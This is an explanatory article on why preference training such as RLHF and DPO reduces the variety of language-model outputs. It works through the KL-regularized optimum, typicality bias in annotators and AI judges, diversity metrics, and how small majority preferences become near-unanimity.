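# Causes of diversity collapse in preference optimization of language models

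## How preference training works and how output variety is measured

Diversity collapse is a large drop in the variety of answers a language model gives to the same prompt when asked many times. It appears in models trained on human preferences, which include almost every chat assistant, and affects jokes, stories and answers to moral questions. Researchers disagree about which part of the training pipeline causes it. Some point to annotators who favour typical text, some to a training objective that concentrates probability, some to the use of a single learned reward to represent people who disagree, and some to narrowing that begins before preference training.

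### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. If it receives the prompt "My mother is dying and keeps asking how my brother is. He is in prison. Should I tell her?", it will continue in any of the ways such a passage might continue. One sample may read like a reply on an advice forum, another like the next page of a novel. Among the samples that give advice, some will recommend telling her the truth and others will recommend lying to spare her, because people who write about such dilemmas recommend both.

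Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with example answers and continue training the model to predict those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors, and its SFT dataset contained about 13,000 prompts.

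The next stage, preference optimization, uses judgments of answers. The SFT model writes two replies to the question about the brother, say "Tell her gently; she has a right to know" and "Say he is well; the truth can only hurt her now". An annotator marks the better one, and the pair is added to a dataset of many thousands. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The judgments also reflect the outlook of whoever makes them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

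The judge can also be another model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) presented a way to train a harmless assistant from a short list of written principles, with no human labels for harms at all. Mixed arrangements are now ordinary. The preference data for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, a recent open model family, includes pairs that a GPT model judged, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

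A heap of pairwise choices still has to become a training signal. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

If two replies have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the truthful reply about the brother, the gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change either reply's chance of being preferred.

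The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically copy the SFT model and add a final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset, where r is the network's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

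In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. For years, the standard algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much each update can change the model.

### The objective and its exact optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if a model is trained only to maximize reward, its best strategy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring text. This is true even if the reward is perfect, because the second-best text still gets zero probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an extreme example. If 51 percent of labelers prefer one reply and the reward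 model captures this accurately, a language model that maximizes reward gives that reply every time.

So developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. For a given prompt, the full objective is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, y is a complete answer and π is the model in training, which assigns a probability π(y) to each possible answer. E[r(y)] is the average reward over answers sampled from π. π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π assigns more probability to answers that are unlikely under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

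This problem has an exact solution, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out together with the reward-model loss and DPO in one notation:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The target distribution π* is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward and rescaled by the constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

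In the example of the question about the brother, β strongly affects how often the model gives each reply. Suppose there are only two possible replies, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the truthful reply's reward is higher by the 0.41 calculated above. When β is 1, the odds in favour of the truth are 1.5 to 1, so the model recommends it in 60 percent of samples, the same share as among the annotators. When β is 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, so the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model recommends the merciful lie in under 2 percent of samples. With a very large β, the split would be nearly even, as in the reference model.

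Rafailov and colleagues write that the KL penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety by preventing the model from collapsing to single high-reward answers. Whether it preserves variety in practice is an empirical question. Some current pipelines omit the penalty, including Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage, which uses automatically checkable rewards.

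Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may poorly describe what people wanted, or the training procedure may fail to reach a good target. Either problem could leave a trained model with too little variety, and the two have different remedies.

### DPO, the shortcut

RLHF means training several networks and sampling from one of them throughout. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning by running the formula for the optimum backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

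r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

The awkward term is Z, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice purely in terms of the language model and its reference. DPO therefore trains the language model directly on the pairs, with the loss

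−log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Each training step of direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as effective as RLHF with PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

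DPO implicitly optimizes the same objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty, so in theory the two methods have the same optimum. In practice, DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs, while RLHF scores answers the model generates during training, so the two can produce somewhat different models from the same preferences.

### Ways of measuring variety

Measured variety depends on which sampled answers are compared. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish per-input diversity, which compares many answers to one prompt, from across-input diversity, which compares one answer from each of many prompts. A model that gives everyone the same advice about a dying mother has low per-input diversity. If it also opened its replies on every other subject with the same sympathetic formula, its across-input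 diversity would be lower too.

If answers fall into a few clear categories, entropy is the natural measure of their variety. It is −Σ p·log p, summed over the categories, where p is the share of answers in each. Its exponential can be interpreted as an effective number of categories, which is exactly 2 for an even split between truth and merciful lie and about 1.1 for the 98-to-2 split that β = 0.1 produced.

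Free text has no ready-made categories, and long answers almost never repeat word for word. Researchers therefore compare answers by some notion of likeness:

- Lexical measures look at wording. The common one counts distinct n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive tokens, and adjusts the count so that short answers do not get an unearned advantage (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD).
- Semantic measures look at meaning. A network such as Sentence-BERT converts each answer into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between vectors.
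- Logical measures use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that decides whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer entailments give a higher score.

Average similarity becomes less sensitive as a set of answers grows more varied, so going from four distinct kinds of answer to eight barely changes it. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) aims to fix this with a score based on the effective number of species, a measure from ecology. The table of similarities between all n answers is divided by n, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues, which sum to one, like probabilities. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen wholly dissimilar ones score 16. If twelve of the sixteen recommend the truth and four recommend the lie, and the similarity function registers only the recommendation,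 the score is about 1.75.

The Vendi score depends on the similarity measure the user chooses, and most users compare sentence vectors. It also ignores quality, so a model that produces sixteen different nonsensical outputs scores very well. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise pairing it with a quality measure.

Wording and view can come apart completely, as two invented sets of replies about the brother show:

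| Replies | Wording | View |
|---|---|---|
| "A gentle lie is the kinder course." "Compassion comes first, so keep this from her." "Sparing her grief matters more than candour." | Varied | One |
| "You should tell her the truth." "You should not tell her the truth." | Almost identical | Two, opposed |

The first set scores as more varied on a lexical measure but should score as less varied on a logical one. A measure based on sentence vectors may rank either set as more varied, because the opposed replies share a topic and nearly all their words.

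Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and found that training made the answers less varied in meaning, while variety in wording stayed level or grew. On a story-writing task, between the base model and the version that reasons before answering, the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and the semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all their tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to about 1.8.

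Some studies also measure variety in the model's predictions for each next token. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates this from variety among finished outputs and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A result for one measure therefore may not hold for the other.

### Three meanings of pluralism

For moral questions, variety matters mostly because it can represent people who disagree. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model might be pluralistic.

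Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 percent of that population would tell the mother the truth, 60 percent of samples should recommend it. This suits a model that simulates survey respondents. However, someone has to choose the population, and for many open-ended questions there are no data on how often people give each answer. The model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

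Overton pluralism means that a single response sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralist adviser would explain the case for honesty and the case for mercy and let the child choose. The difficulty is deciding which answers to include, because a careless choice produces false balance.

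Steerable pluralism means the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. For example, when asked about a lie that would comfort a mother, the model condemns it if told to answer as a strict Kantian and recommends it if told to put her comfort above everything. Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead the model to give stereotyped answers.

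These aims require different amounts of variety between answers to the same question. A model that gave the same balanced survey of views every time would satisfy Overton pluralism but score close to the minimum on every per-input diversity measure described above, so a low score on a moral question is ambiguous until someone reads the answers. The same survey would be useless for simulating a population, where each sample has to take a side and the samples together have to match the population's proportions.

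### "Mode collapse" and an early controlled study

The phenomenon is usually called mode collapse, a term first used for generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that could get stuck on a few types of picture. The term entered discussion of language models through a forum post, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), about the OpenAI model text-davinci-002, which gave near-identical replies to questions that its base model answered in many ways. The post at first attributed this to RLHF, but a later correction said credible sources had told its author that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. Anecdotes about one closed model could not settle whether RLHF causes mode collapse. A later post was titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, and a commenter replied that reinforcement learning has long had this problem.

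Kirk and colleagues tested how RLHF affects output diversity in a 2024 ICLR paper. Their main model, LLaMA 7B, is now dated, but the design still serves as a template. They trained LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF at a β of 0.05. They also compared best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. To measure per-input diversity, they drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts from the SFT and RLHF models and applied the lexical, semantic and logical measures.

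RLHF produced better but far less varied summaries than SFT. Per-input diversity fell steeply on the lexical and semantic measures, but the logical measure showed no meaningful difference for LLaMA. In a parallel experiment on OPT, a family of open models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, all three measures fell at every size. The largest OPT model's lexical score fell from 0.79 to 0.07 and its semantic score from 0.45 to 0.06, so its 16 summaries of each input say almost the same thing in almost the same words. The disagreement between the two model families on the logical measure makes the results less conclusive for moral views, because that measure is the closest of the three to a difference of opinion.

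The diversity gap between SFT and RLHF was much smaller across outputs for different posts. Best-of-16 matched or exceeded SFT on the lexical and semantic measures of this across-input diversity. Because best-of-16 also uses a reward model, the reward model alone cannot explain RLHF's loss of across-input diversity.

Kirk and colleagues found a clear result on summarization, but not on instruction following, the task closest to what chat assistants do. Their initial instruction-following tests, on another group's LLaMA 7B models, showed no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that the measures were unsuitable, because they work best on outputs of about a sentence and RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which distorts the comparison. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the effect on instruction following unresolved. The diversity comparison also began at SFT,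 so it cannot show how much diversity had been lost before preference training started.

They retrained the LLaMA summarizer with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, expecting that keeping the model closer to the more varied SFT model might restore some variety. Raising β instead lowered per-input diversity further, and summary quality generally fell too. This conflicts with the formula for the optimum, in which a larger β moves the target distribution towards the SFT model. The most likely explanation is that these training runs did not reach their target distributions, in which case the target distribution cannot fully explain the lost variety.

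## Annotators' preference for typical text

Even a perfect optimizer maximizes the reward it is given, so improving the algorithm would not remove a bias in the preferences behind that reward. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) argues that preference data contain a "typicality bias", meaning that when two answers are equally good, annotators tend to prefer the more familiar or predictable one. A reward model that captured human preferences without error would capture this tendency too, and training would push the language model towards conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) notes that problems of this kind persist however large the preference dataset grows.

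### The psychology of familiar text

The hypothesis draws on several old findings about human judgment. The mere-exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968, is people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Research on processing fluency suggests that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read. Schema congruity theory predicts that people accept information less critically when it fits their schemas, or mental models of how things of a given kind usually go. An annotator comparing two replies about the brother in prison may therefore favour the one that opens with familiar words of sympathy, and mistake ease of reading for good advice.

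The psychological evidence supports a weaker claim than that people always prefer the most typical text. In many exposure experiments, people's liking for something rises with repetition and then falls. Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1989), in *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation*, which Zhang and colleagues cite for schema congruity, report three experiments whose data were consistent with the idea that people rate moderately unusual products above both those that fit their category exactly and those that clash with it. If annotators judged text in the same way, they would prefer an answer somewhat less typical than the most typical one available.

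### How a small bias becomes a large one

Zhang and colleagues write the reward that annotators' choices reveal as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true(y) is how useful answer y really is, and log π_ref(y) is the log-probability a base model assigns to y. This log-probability serves as a measure of typicality because base models learn to predict large amounts of ordinary text. The weight α sets the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt.

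The effect on training follows from the formula for the optimum, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Putting the biased reward into it turns the sum inside the exponential into a product:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp(α · log π_ref(y)/β) · exp(ε/β) / Z

The factor containing α equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The factor containing ε is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Combining the two powers of π_ref leaves

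π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". If several answers are equally useful, the r_true factor is the same for all of them and only π_ref(y)^γ distinguishes them. With no bias, γ is 1 and the trained model keeps the reference model's proportions. With any positive α, γ exceeds 1 and the likelier answers gain at the expense of the rest. Typicality acts as a tiebreaker, and ties are common in jokes, stories and other tasks with many good answers.

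Suppose annotators find three replies about the brother equally good: tell the truth, tell a merciful lie, or change the subject. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring these (γ = 2) gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The table shows the effect of lowering β with α held at 0.57, one of the values Zhang and colleagues estimated.

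| Setting | γ | Truth | Lie | Change of subject | Effective number of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, any β | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| β = 0.57 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 1.2 |
| β = 0.05 | 12.4 | 0.998 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | 1.0 |

The bias affects the trained model only through the ratio α/β. If α is zero, tied answers keep their original proportions even under a very weak KL penalty, and if β is very large, even a strong bias has little effect. Halving β raises the exponent as much as doubling α. Because the contributions of the data (α) and the objective (β) multiply, it makes little sense to ask what share of the effect belongs to each. Developers usually choose a small β, so a bias too slight to notice in any single judgment could in principle dominate the trained model.

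### The test on HelpSteer

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues needed data that separated an answer's quality from its overall appeal. They used NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), in which a 43-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Around 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, without comparing them with each other.

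Zhang and colleagues used correctness to measure true quality and helpfulness to measure reward. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. For each model, they then used logistic regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference between the two answers' averages. The coefficient, their estimate of α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49, still far above zero.

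An appendix extends the check to four more preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five Gemma, Qwen and Llama base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Most of these datasets have no separate rating for correctness, so the check can't distinguish a preference for typical text from a preference for good text. The judges also differ between datasets, as people compared the summaries in OpenAI's TL;DR dataset but GPT-4 annotated UltraFeedback.

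### Whether likely text is simply better

Matching on correctness leaves much of an answer's quality uncontrolled. Two answers can contain the same facts while one is well organized and the other is rambling. Wang and colleagues define coherence as consistency and clarity of expression, and in their data it correlated with helpfulness at 0.63. To measure coherence automatically in their own trained models, they used perplexity under the base model Llama 2 13B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so they used the same property of text to measure clarity that Zhang and colleagues use to measure typicality. We would therefore expect a positive α even from unbiased annotators, if they found clear answers more helpful. HelpSteer has ratings for coherence and verbosity that a regression could include as controls, but the published regressions control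 only for correctness.

The published odds ratios imply that the likelihood gap within a pair had a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) among the matched pairs and about 1.3 among all pairs. Answers that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ more in likelihood, which suggests that likelihood carries some information about correctness. *When are likely answers right?*, another ICML 2026 paper, found that such a relationship often exists but depends on the task, the model and the sampling method. HelpSteer's scale has only five levels, so two answers that both score 3 can still differ in accuracy, and their likelihoods may reflect the difference.

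A cleaner test would use texts that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried and failed to build pairs of such texts from short stories by Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more common, made the stories less predictable but also produced incoherent ones. In one story, a river appears on a map, and one line later the river has not existed for centuries. Picking the less predictable stories from ordinary samples had the same problem.

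The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable, and preferred the more predictable one in six. But three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable stories. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers chose half of them to be extreme, but the comparison illustrates how a preference for predictable text can be a sensible preference for coherent text.

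Human ratings also depart from the straight-line relation in the formula. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate continuations written by GPT-2. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, because the most likely continuations tended to be repetitive. Fewer than 0.5 percent of ordinary samples lay beyond the turning point, so a straight line may fit the answers in a preference dataset quite well. But an exponent of 6.7 moves the target distribution towards extremely likely text, where ratings no longer follow the line. A reward model that had learned the real curve would stop rewarding further increases in likelihood at the turning point.

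Any reward that rises with likelihood concentrates the target distribution, so the amount of collapse hardly depends on whether α measures bias or quality. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because if α mostly reflects clarity, correcting for it would restore variety partly by making worse answers more likely.

### Single tokens and whole answers

The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. The two differ by a factor of T, the number of tokens in the answer. If annotators respond to the average, the bias term is (α/T) · log π_ref(y), and for answers of equal length the exponent becomes

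γ = 1 + α/(β · T)

HelpSteer answers average 497 characters, or roughly 120 tokens. At that length, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent drops from 6.7 to about 1.05. If the three replies about the brother were single texts of that length, the most likely one would make up 51 percent of samples instead of 97 percent.

The version for whole answers is also an implausible description of annotators. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, usually by a sizeable fraction of a nat or more, so annotators with an α of 0.57 on that scale would overwhelmingly choose the shortest answer. Wang and colleagues found a mild tendency toward longer answers, with a correlation of 0.26 between verbosity and helpfulness.

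A per-token bias can still have a large effect on style. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the alternative had 1.42 times the odds of being preferred. Training at β = 0.1 raises that figure to the tenth power, which multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the more typical answer by about 33. This would move a model strongly towards smooth, predictable prose. It would have little effect on the choice between answers that are about equally predictable word for word, as "tell her the truth" and "spare her" probably are. Typicality bias, as measured on HelpSteer, therefore better explains why a model's stories sound alike than why it always recommends the same side of a dilemma.

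The formula also uses the same model to measure typicality and as the reference for the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but the reference for the penalty is usually the SFT model. If the two models are separate, the optimum is proportional to π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β). The bias still favours text that is likely under the base model, but the optimum no longer applies a single exponent to one distribution, and SFT may already have changed which answers are most likely.

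### AI judges and reward models

Preference data often come from AI judges, and several of these favour likely text more than people do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between answers from two models. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the answers and compared open models' choices with the human votes. Vicuna 7B and 13B, Koala 13B, a 12-billion-parameter Open Assistant model, and later Llama 2 and Llama 3 models all favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. For most judges, whether they had written the answer themselves made little difference. The human votes provide a baseline for quality on the same pairs, so the models' stronger preference for low perplexity is better evidence of bias than the HelpSteer coefficient.

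*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* found a similar excess preference for typical text in 2024, when GPT-4 rated summaries that experts had also rated. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings when the source document was less predictable, while the experts' ratings showed no such correlation. The quality of the summaries does not easily explain this difference.

The size of the effect varies considerably. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the perplexity gap and the preferences of the judge model M-Prometheus-14B. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges' preference for answers from their own model family fell by 61 percent after adjusting for the likelihood the judge assigned to each answer. The paper leaves open whether likelihood is the cause.

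The bias could compound if training on such judgments made the next generation of judges prefer predictable text more strongly. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested for this in OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two open 7-billion-parameter model families, by asking the model from each training stage which of two short stories was better. The OLMo-2 base model favored the more predictable story by about 2.6 percentage points on an average pair, and the base model behind Zephyr showed no clear preference. Further training increased the preference by less than one point in every case, but with only ten story prompts, the experiment could have missed an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. Because the models judged the stories by answering a prompt, the experiment doesn't measure the reward that DPO implicitly learns.

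Separately trained reward models show a related tendency. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined the scores that ten reward models gave to individual tokens. All ten gave higher scores to more frequent English words on a prompt about the "best" thing, and seven did so on a prompt about the "worst". The pattern remained after controlling for how positive or negative each word was. Length can't confound scores for single tokens as it can for whole answers, but a word's frequency in English is only a rough guide to how likely it is in context.

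### How much of the collapse it explains

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse. The evidence for this causal role is a regression and a derivation. To measure its contribution directly, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on ordinary preferences and once on preferences corrected for typicality, and compare how varied the outputs are. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work. Their prompting remedy, verbalized sampling, could work whatever caused the collapse, so its success wouldn't show that typicality bias was the cause.

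Under their theory, the trained model's most likely answer among equally good ones should be the same as the base model's, which researchers can check without new training. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compared base and chat versions of several models on prompts that call for a number from a given distribution. The most likely token was the same in 48 percent of cases, far more than if each model had chosen at random among many numbers. But training changed the most likely token in about half the cases, and raising probabilities to a power can never do that.

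Stories also fit the prediction poorly. When current models are given little direction, they often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that the name is uncommon in literature and web text. Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contain any of 11 unusual words that mark this kind of story, yet those stories have a disproportionate influence on what the model writes. This counts against the psychological explanation, because annotators are unlikely to have chosen the name for its familiarity. It doesn't refute the formula, because a rare name can still be the most likely one if thousands of others share the remaining probability.

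Annotators also prefer some kinds of atypical text. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) imitated the feedback process with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that included certain words that language models overuse. The best-known overused word is "delve", which attracted attention because people seldom write it. Such preferences can make a model's writing both more repetitive and less like ordinary prose.

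The timing of the shift towards typical text also fits the theory poorly. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable the stories from each training stage were to a base model from the other family. Zephyr's stories were 24.9 percent less surprising per token than its base model's after SFT, and 24.0 percent less after DPO. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 9.2 percent after SFT and 7.0 percent after DPO. In both families, the shift came before any training on preferences, and DPO slightly reversed it.

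Excessive uniformity is also not universal among models trained to act as assistants. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small Gemma and Qwen models, measuring how often two samples coincided or how similar they were, and compared the results with the same measures for people. On survey questions, three of the four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as human respondents. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models gave more varied solutions than human programmers did. Because the study compared models with people rather than with their own base versions, its results don't contradict a sharpening effect. However, a bias common to nearly all preference data can't explain why the results differ so much between models and tasks.

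The formula also predicts that a larger β will restore variety. Kirk and colleagues increased β from 0.01 to 1.0 in their LLaMA 7B experiments. With α at 0.57, this should have cut the exponent from 58 to about 1.6, yet the summaries became less varied.

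## A training objective that concentrates probability

Removing every bias from the preference data would not guarantee varied answers. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026) worked out what a model would do if training maximized the standard objective exactly, with unlimited computing power and good data. They found that, under common settings, the model would still put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. If they are right, diversity collapse is the optimal solution to the objective developers chose, and better optimization would bring models closer to it.

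### The balance between two answers

Dividing the target probability of one answer by that of another cancels the constant Z. After taking logarithms, this leaves

log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

The first term on the right measures how much more likely answer a is than answer b under the reference model. The second is the reward for a minus the reward for b, divided by β. These two terms determine the relative probability of any two answers, so researchers can calculate it without training a model. The equation also works for groups of answers. If all replies that recommend telling the mother the truth earn one reward, and all that recommend the merciful lie earn another, the equation compares the total probability of the two groups.

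When the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the first term is zero and the odds favoring the higher-reward answer are exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues take a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The exponent is then 100, so the higher-reward answer becomes about 2.7 × 10^43 times as likely as the other.

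How much this matters for preference training depends on β and the scale of the rewards. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward gap of 0.1 means that 52.5 percent of annotators prefer the better answer, which is close to an even split. With a β of 0.1, the better answer would make up 73 percent of samples, and with a β of 0.01, more than 99.99 percent. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

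When two answers earn equal rewards, the second term is zero, so the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β. Equal rewards are the norm in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one, for instance in mathematics. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a familiar method in 50 percent of samples, by an unusual but valid method in 0.1 percent, and fails in the rest. Training that eliminates the failures roughly doubles each method's share, to 99.8 and 0.2 percent.

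*SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, describes the same limit, in which a rare correct solution gains only in proportion to its starting probability. It also says training sharpens the reference model's most likely regions. But the formula predicts no sharpening among equally rewarded solutions, so the familiar method, which was 500 times as common as the unusual one before training, is still 500 times as common afterwards.

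GX-Chen and colleagues treat this second case as a failure too, because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If collapse instead means a drop in variety, equal rewards explain less of it. Training removes the wrong answers but adds no variety among the right ones, so a model that favored some right answers before training still favors them afterward.

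### From a majority to near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, applied this analysis to people who disagree. If a share p of raters prefers answer a to answer b, the Bradley–Terry model sets the reward gap at log[p/(1 − p)]. Putting that into the ratio gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

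The objective therefore raises the odds among raters to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers of RLHF and DPO models typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows the effect when the reference model is evenly split.

| Raters who prefer the majority answer | Model's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
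| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With an 80/20 split and a β of 0.1, the minority answer gets about 0.0001 percent of the probability, or about one response in a million. A 51/49 split remains close at a β of 0.1 but becomes mostly one-sided at 0.01, so values at the lower end of the usual range reduce diversity far more than those at the upper end.

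The same amplification affects which methods a model uses to solve problems. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem on which 60 percent of the preferred samples use synthetic geometry and 40 percent use coordinates, but only coordinates will work. At a β of 0.1, the coordinate method falls to 1.7 percent of samples. Ten attempts then have about a 16 percent chance of including it, whereas without amplification they would almost certainly include it.

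They also argue that RLHF would remove harmless variation in wording, because a model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people had no strong preference between them. This is overstated for values of β at the upper end of the range. If 51 percent of people prefer one synonym, a model trained with a β of 0.1 still uses the other in 40 percent of samples. The prediction holds only if β is near 0.01 or the preference is clearer.

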